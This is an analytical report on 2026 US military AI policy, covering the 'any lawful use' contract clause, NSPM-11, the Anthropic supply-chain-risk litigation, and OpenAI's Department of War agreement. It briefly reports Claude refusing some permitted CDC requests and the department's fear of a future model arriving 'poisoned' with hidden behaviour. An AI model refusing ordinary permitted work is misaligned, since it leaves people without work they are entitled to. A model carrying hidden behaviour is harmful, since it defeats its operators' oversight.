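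To enforce the second demand, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The clause makes the law the only limit on how the department uses a model. Previously, a company's usage policy could form part of the contract, and the department would then break the contract if it used the model for a task the policy prohibited, even if the task was legal.

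The clause's effect depends on what the law already forbids, because the clause itself does not legalise anything. The law forbids little on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans weapons that pick their own targets. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite. A company that signs the clause therefore gives up its own limit on autonomous weapons and relies on one that the department, its customer, can change.

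In practice the clause has been less strict than Hegseth's wording. Anthropic refused the clause. OpenAI says its contract bars using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, so the department seems willing to accept some written limits. By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

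### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. "Adaptation" means fitting commercial or open-source AI to military and intelligence work, and building systems in-house where commercial ones won't do. Under "assurance", agencies must ensure their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under "accountability", agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads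 are responsible for compliance.

The rule with the most direct effect on companies is in the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Any army would want this, just as it would want fighter aircraft that the manufacturer could not ground during a war. But AI companies also use their control over a model to correct dangerous faults and to enforce their usage policies, ultimately by cutting off customers who break them. Hegseth's clause removes the company's own limits on use, and under Trump's memorandum a company could not enforce such limits even if it had them.

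Hegseth had not asked for anything like this rule in January. It appeared only after Anthropic had refused his clause, so that dispute probably explains it better than any new move by a foreign rival. Trump did cite foreign competition in his opening paragraphs, complaining that rivals were using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He also blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for making the country dependent on single vendors. It is hard to blame Memorandum 25 for that dependence, given what Biden had told officials about procurement.

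Trump directed agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, the contracts and subcontract work of companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Under that wording, one refusal should not be enough to trigger termination. Agencies may end a contract either for convenience, which normally means paying the company for work already done, or for default, which can leave the company liable for the cost of a replacement. They can grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

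Trump also rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework of prohibited uses. He set a 90-day deadline for three replacements: an updated Directive 3000.09, a general policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex.

### What changed and what stayed

| Subject | Biden's rules, October 2024 | Rules since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company use restrictions | Left to each contract | Department of War contracts must allow any lawful use |
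| Company control of a system | No rule | No power to disable or alter it without approval |
| Prohibited purposes | Long list, including emotion reading and biometric sorting | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Required before high-impact uses | Required across all the agencies |
| Human control | People oversee high-impact uses | Systems must be steerable and controllable |
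| Nuclear decisions | A human stays in the loop | Not mentioned |
| Responsibility | Agency heads and chief AI officers | Commanders and agency heads at every level |
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 until its update, then yearly review |

Trump kept more of Biden's document than his attack on it as "outdated" would suggest. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the Pentagon's old principle that operators must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. He ordered research into making AI more reliable and controllable, called for a test range, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to draw up standard testing methods. Rocco reported in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies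 for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum.

The purpose of the testing has narrowed, though. Trump wants to test whether a system is secure, dependable and compatible with others. Biden's framework also required agencies to consider whom a system might harm. The new standard for surveillance is whether an activity is authorised and lawful. Lawful but intrusive uses that Biden had prohibited, such as inferring people's politics from their faces, are therefore no longer banned by name. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had paid only "lip service" to rights.

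A law still in force partly substitutes for the nuclear rule. In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

Under either president, written rules may not be followed in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines for responsible AI, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The surveyed projects included software for recognising targets.

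### The overdue directive

The update to Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September 2026. In June, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. Neither a replacement nor the general governance policy was publicly known by early December, though the department may have finished either document without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public statement of American policy on human judgment over the use of force.

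Trump's instructions give only a rough idea of what the new directive will contain. He asked for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". His memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only in the complaint about foreign rivals. A weapon that attacked only where and when a general had authorised could respect the chain of command even if no person considered any particular target. The 2023 directive already permits much of that, but it requires senior officials to check that commanders can exercise enough judgment. A new version could drop that check or keep every safeguard without contradicting Trump's instructions. Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, but that was a forecast made a week after the signing.

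There are respectable reasons to revise the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition because a human gives the final order, even if that person approves dozens of recommendations an hour. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring this software under the rules. The same analysis notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help it keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen it.

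Vincent (2026) reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that one senator wrote to the department in June to ask how the revised directive would protect against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI may now propose targets faster than people can verify them.

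Without waiting for the new text, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. Vincent obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### Who should set the terms of war

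The government bases its case on democratic authority. The fact sheet that the White House issued with NSPM-11 describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter", which leaves no place for a company's board. Voters can remove a president who handles a war badly, but not a chief executive whose usage policy leaves soldiers without a tool they were counting on. If every supplier has its own policy, an officer using several models also has to remember several sets of rules, any of which may change without notice.

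This is a strong argument against letting a company interfere with a system after soldiers have come to depend on it. It is a weaker argument for the "any lawful use" clause, because a supplier that states its limits before signing does not command anybody. The government can accept those limits, go elsewhere or build its own system, which Trump's memorandum expressly allows. Democratic authority belongs to Congress and the courts as well as the president, but neither of the 2026 policies went through Congress, and voters will not be able to judge the classified annex.

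The main objection is that "lawful" is a weak standard while the law is out of date. Legislators wrote most surveillance law when people had to do the watching, and the labor involved protected most of the population. Agencies can lawfully buy large commercial datasets, including phone location records. With AI, they could combine these into profiles of millions of people without breaking a rule, because nobody expected to need one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the same complaint about weapons in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: "I do not believe that current law is keeping up with advancing AI technology."

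Supporters of the clause can answer that Congress should change the law, and that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. In principle, they are right. But until Congress acts, the new rules leave the executive branch, advised by its own lawyers, to decide what happens in cases the law doesn't cover.

### How easily a later president could reverse it

The new rules are legally very easy to reverse. A president can cancel NSPM-11 with a signature, as Trump cancelled Memorandum 25 nineteen months after Biden signed it. A new secretary could withdraw Hegseth's memorandum the same day. The contracts would still contain the clause, but it gives the government permission without imposing a duty, so a later administration could restrict its own use of AI by internal directive without renegotiating them.

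Congress has put one small part of the rules on military AI into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 includes an autonomous weapons waiver policy, which LawAI lists among the act's notable AI provisions. According to AGORA, the defence department must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, give its reasons, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last. A president cannot remove this requirement without Congress. But it applies only after a waiver, so if a revised directive no longer required the senior review, the department could skip that review without having to report it. A Senate panel approved further rules in the summer of 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that the bill would write some of the directive's testing procedures into law, and that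 it calls for human judgment without specifying what that involves.

The practical consequences would be harder to undo. Companies that rewrote their policies to win contracts would not have to restore the old ones. The Autonomous Warfare Command needs a statute to become a full combatant command, and if Congress passes one, a later president could not abolish the command alone. Hegseth's officials wrote in November that if Congress does not, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". A later secretary could take back those authorities.

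## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In the autumn of 2025, a few months before Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard contract term, the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept much the same wording and remove all its restrictions on how the department used Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and excluded it from defence contracts. The department made a separate designation under each of two laws. One federal court has struck down the first, and another has upheld the second.

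### From negotiation to ultimatum

The fullest account of the talks is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Until the talks, the department had been satisfied with Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's terms were looser than Anthropic's public policy, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The two limits had been in the terms from the start, and no official had called them a security risk.

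From December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Once a model was reliable enough, the first objection would lapse, but the second would remain because better models make mass surveillance easier. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

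Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and in February he gave an interview to the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

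Lin found these threats contradictory, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. The threats are consistent if the department mainly objected to the restrictions, but not if it feared sabotage, because it would be reckless to force a suspected saboteur to supply software to the armed forces.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

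The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Agencies with no military role, including the federal housing finance regulator, cut off Claude within days.

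### The department's case

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company believed someone had crossed its limits. The department would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

In his account, the risk had grown as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed an "approval role" in operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

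Some of this had a basis in fact. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could seek an exception to one of the limits by calling the company in real time. An officer facing incoming missiles would have good reason to object to that arrangement. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

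The department's concern would apply even if Anthropic meant no harm. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. But a refusal that delays work at a health agency could lead to deaths in combat. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He writes that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

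Anthropic replied with a technical account that the department did not rebut. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it. This also meant Anthropic could not enforce its two limits by technical means. They were promises in a contract, and the company could not directly see whether the department kept them.

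By 24 March Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The department argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", with hidden behaviour that reflected the company's moral views. Tests might well miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, but this is true of any supplier's model, and the department conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than other "black box" models. Its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it distrusted the company.

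Officials' conduct suggests they trusted Anthropic more than the memorandum implied. On 4 March, the morning after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy Mythos.

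### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received a notice the next day but did not see the determination under the second law until 19 March. The company sued in both courts on 9 March. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic had to split its case because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

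| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared act | Sabotage, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
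| Position in late November | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin suspended the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on 26 March, and ruled against all three in August. On the designation, she held that the 2010 law deals with covert acts. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and a supplier that openly states its terms is not acting covertly. She reasoned that the law's limits would mean nothing if the department could call a company an adversary for bargaining stubbornly.

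Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not do so. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. Lin held that Anthropic was denied due process because it had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute supported it.

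Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance", and Michael had listed its statements to the press among the reasons for the designation. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to stop buying Claude. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) endorsed the ruling and called the security allegations flimsy.

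The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of military AI during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

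The judges split the same way in September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He stressed the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

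The wording of the 2018 law makes that conclusion easier to reach. "Subvert" implies an intent to harm. "Manipulate" can too, but it can also just mean to handle or control something. In that wider sense, a company might manipulate a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it acted honestly and told its customer. And because the law refers to "any person", the department does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary.

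In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues mainly that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the legislative history points to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

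Henderson dissented on statutory grounds. She concluded that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, so the law did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide whether the exclusion was retaliation.

Her objection to the breadth of the government's power is hard to answer on the facts of this case. The department was worried about unpredictable behaviour and restrictions chosen by the supplier. Every large language model is somewhat unpredictable, and nearly every developer restricts what its models will do. If those two features are enough, the secretary could designate almost any AI company he falls out with. The majority's best answer is that judges know less than the department about military risk, and that lives could be lost if they wrongly rule for the company, whereas the opposite mistake costs money.

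### Did Anthropic lose its contracts for its limits or for its speech?

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas rejected the retaliation claim. He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the two, because Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding and the department had responded through 2024 and 2025 by expanding its business with the company. Talks continued even after Amodei's essay in January, and the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

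Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. She pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years, so they could not by themselves explain a sudden loss of trust, whereas the publicity was new. She also required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, while Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

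Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the government publicly, so the events after it cannot show which of the two prompted the penalty. The meeting two days earlier is better evidence. Hegseth threatened the designation there and made it depend on the contract term, which supports Katsas's view. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because he would have had no reason to discuss the company's press statements in a purely contractual dispute. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic would have lost its defence work for the refusal alone, and that anger at its public stance made the penalty much harsher, since a disagreement over military terms does not explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

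That explanation also makes the two rulings less contradictory than they look. Lin was judging the whole campaign against the company, including Trump's ban and the order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only its exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

The D.C. Circuit's account is more troubling for AI safety norms. If Katsas is right, the department excluded Anthropic because of the limits themselves and can lawfully exclude other companies for the same reason. In Lin's account, the government broke the law by punishing a critic, and a company that kept the same limits quietly might have lost only a contract.

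On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast. In the meantime, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the department and its contractors may not use it on defence contracts.

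### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

On 27 February, the day of Trump's ban, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. The next day it published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contracts for keeping. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal, but the contract language may explain why.

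The opening clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It therefore permits any lawful use that a later clause does not restrict. Planning an attack, recommending targets and breaking into foreign networks can all be lawful. The department decides its own operational requirements, and the clause does not name the protocols.

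The clause on weapons is much narrower than the red line it is meant to protect. Under it, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither federal statute nor Directive 3000.09 requires a human decision on each attack, so the department could use an OpenAI model to direct a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's senior reviews. Anthropic's limit did not depend on whether law or policy required human control.

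The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". If an agency could lawfully let software make a decision, this clause would not stop it. Another sentence requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive.

The original terms on surveillance mostly restated existing law. The department promised that when it handled private information in intelligence work, it would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several named statutes and orders. It also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but even loosely constrained monitoring could satisfy that wording. The last term barred using the system for domestic law enforcement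 except as allowed by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, a nineteenth-century statute that restricts the use of troops as police.

The amendment of 2 March was a real improvement. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban expressly covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Agencies can lawfully buy such data, so OpenAI obtained a limit that went beyond the law and was close to one Anthropic had sought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

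The amendment still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out information about Americans that the department gathers while looking for something else, which was one of Amodei's worries. The new sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits, though the specific mention of purchased data makes that argument difficult.

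In a memorandum dated the same day as the amendment, Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". By then the department had accepted at least one such constraint from OpenAI, so it was evidently willing to negotiate limits on lawful uses with a supplier it liked.

### Whether OpenAI's limits would survive a change in the rules

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that the current standards would still apply if the government relaxed them. The published language only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the date of the directive it relies on, and a court would probably hold the department to that version. But the promise about autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means the policy in force when someone uses the system.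 If the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 required less human control, the promise would probably weaken too. The surveillance terms cite some laws by year, but those years identify the statutes and do not clearly exclude later amendments.

The March amendment's ban on deliberate surveillance is stronger because the amendment itself spells out the prohibition. Congress could legalize more kinds of surveillance without changing what the department promised OpenAI, unless the ban's opening reference to applicable laws overrides the rest of its wording.

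As safeguards beyond the contract, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the department. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. The cloud-only restriction is a serious practical obstacle to such weapons, because an enemy can jam a drone's connection to a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon that needs no further instructions after launch.

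These safeguards let OpenAI check whether the department is keeping its promises, which Anthropic could not do. They also give OpenAI far more power to interrupt a military operation, because it can update the software that screens the department's requests, whereas Anthropic could not change Claude after delivery. If the department's main fear was a supplier that could change or stop a system in wartime, it excluded Anthropic and signed a contract with a company more able to do that.

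OpenAI's final remedy is to end the contract if the department breaks it. However, Trump's June memorandum makes it hard for a supplier to withdraw a system that American forces depend on, and a supplier that tried would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Amodei, by contrast, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that a news site published and Lin's order quotes. The phrase fits the weapons clause better than the amended terms on surveillance.

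### How far the penalty entrenched the change

Anthropic accepted a financial risk to keep its two limits. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though it made these estimates while trying to prove harm in court. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures. Some customers may also have admired the company for refusing.

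Even so, this is better evidence of a sincerely held limit than any promise companies had made by January 2024, because keeping it was expensive. It is also evidence of how much Anthropic had loosened its limits since 2023, when it broadly banned weapons and battlefield uses. By the end of the talks, it was willing to drop nearly every restriction on military customers except the two it went to court over.

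The penalty was probably meant to influence other suppliers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic now argues the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The threat is strongest for companies that already depend on government work and much weaker for developers with no defence customers.

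The change is less secure than the government's victory in September suggests. The full court may still reverse that decision, and Lin's ruling still protects companies from a boycott of their unrelated business. The department also failed to make Anthropic give up its limits, and it conceded part of one of those limits to OpenAI.

Officials also did not argue that the forbidden uses were good. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and OpenAI reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. No one defended such surveillance as the Bush administration had defended harsh interrogation. Trump and Hegseth openly rejected the idea that a company may set the limits. In the torture case, officials cited an outside threat as the reason to loosen a rule, whereas the department treated Anthropic's rule as the threat. The D.C. Circuit allowed the department to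 act on that view.

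## Whether one company's change led to the next

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened their limits on military use one after another, and by May 2026 eight suppliers had agreed to let the Department of War use their AI for any lawful operation. Each company's change may have made it easier for the next to loosen its own limits, but companies can also change in sequence for separate reasons or because the same customer pressed all of them.

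### How a cascade works

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a riot to explain chain reactions. Each person's risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so many people will join only after others have. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose six firms each have a rule against military work, and a firm that drops its rule alone will get bad publicity. Each firm's threshold is the number of other firms that must drop their rules before it drops its own. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first firm drops its rule, then the second, and so on until all six have done so. If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first firm still drops its rule, but no others follow because each is waiting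 for at least two firms.

In Granovetter's notation, F(n) is the number of firms whose threshold is n or lower. If n firms have moved by one round, F(n) firms will have moved by the next, and the process ends when F(n) equals n. In the first case, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and the number of firms that have moved rises to 6. In the second, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the process ends after one firm moves.

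| Situation | Thresholds | Firms that have moved, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Second firm more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, then no more |
| Second firm more cautious, with a penalty for holding out | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Starting case, with public support for holding out | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |

A penalty makes holding out harder, so firms give in after fewer others have. In the table, the penalty lowers every threshold above 0 by one, which is enough to restart the stalled cascade. Support from customers or staff raises thresholds instead, and if every threshold rises by one, no firm is willing to go first. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the threshold of a real AI company.

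A penalty can also encourage the behavior it punishes. Granovetter notes that when police arrive at a riot, they make taking part riskier but may make it more attractive to people with strong political views. A company that has built its reputation on safety might likewise gain from a public fight with the Pentagon.

The average threshold is almost the same in the first two cases, 2.5 and about 2.7, yet six firms give way in the first and only one in the second. Concluding from this that the first industry had no principles and the second had plenty would be the kind of inference Granovetter warns against. He also separates thresholds from beliefs, citing interviews with delinquent boys who stole cars with their friends although most of them thought it was wrong. A company could similarly drop a limit that its leaders still believed in.

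In his original article, actors never move early or late by accident. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the article also included no empirical test. They give each actor a probability of moving equal to 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the actor's threshold and L is the share of the group that has already moved, both in percent, and m sets how closely actors stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a value they use, each of the two firms with a threshold of 2 in the stalled case has about a 3% chance of moving early in any round. A stalled cascade can therefore restart by accident, perhaps because a new chief executive dislikes the old rule.

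### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI. Reflection is a start-up working on open-source models.

The War Department published no contracts. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives only one condition, that the technology be for "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) likewise announced that its technology was "for lawful use". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth in July that Congress had received no further details, and asked whether all eight companies had signed the same terms.

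The companies probably did not all accept the same terms. Nvidia agreed not to impose usage policies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Redmond Magazine (2026). By contrast, OpenAI has published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it confirmed in May that its agreement was the one it had announced two months earlier. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) reported that one company's agreement called for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The article's source did not name the company.

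It may have been Google, which had extended its existing contract to classified networks a few days before. According to a press report that Reuters could not verify, carried by The Jerusalem Post, Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the report is accurate, his criticism is fair, because "should not" usually expresses an expectation, and Google gave up the means to enforce it. OpenAI, by contrast,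 kept control of its safety software.

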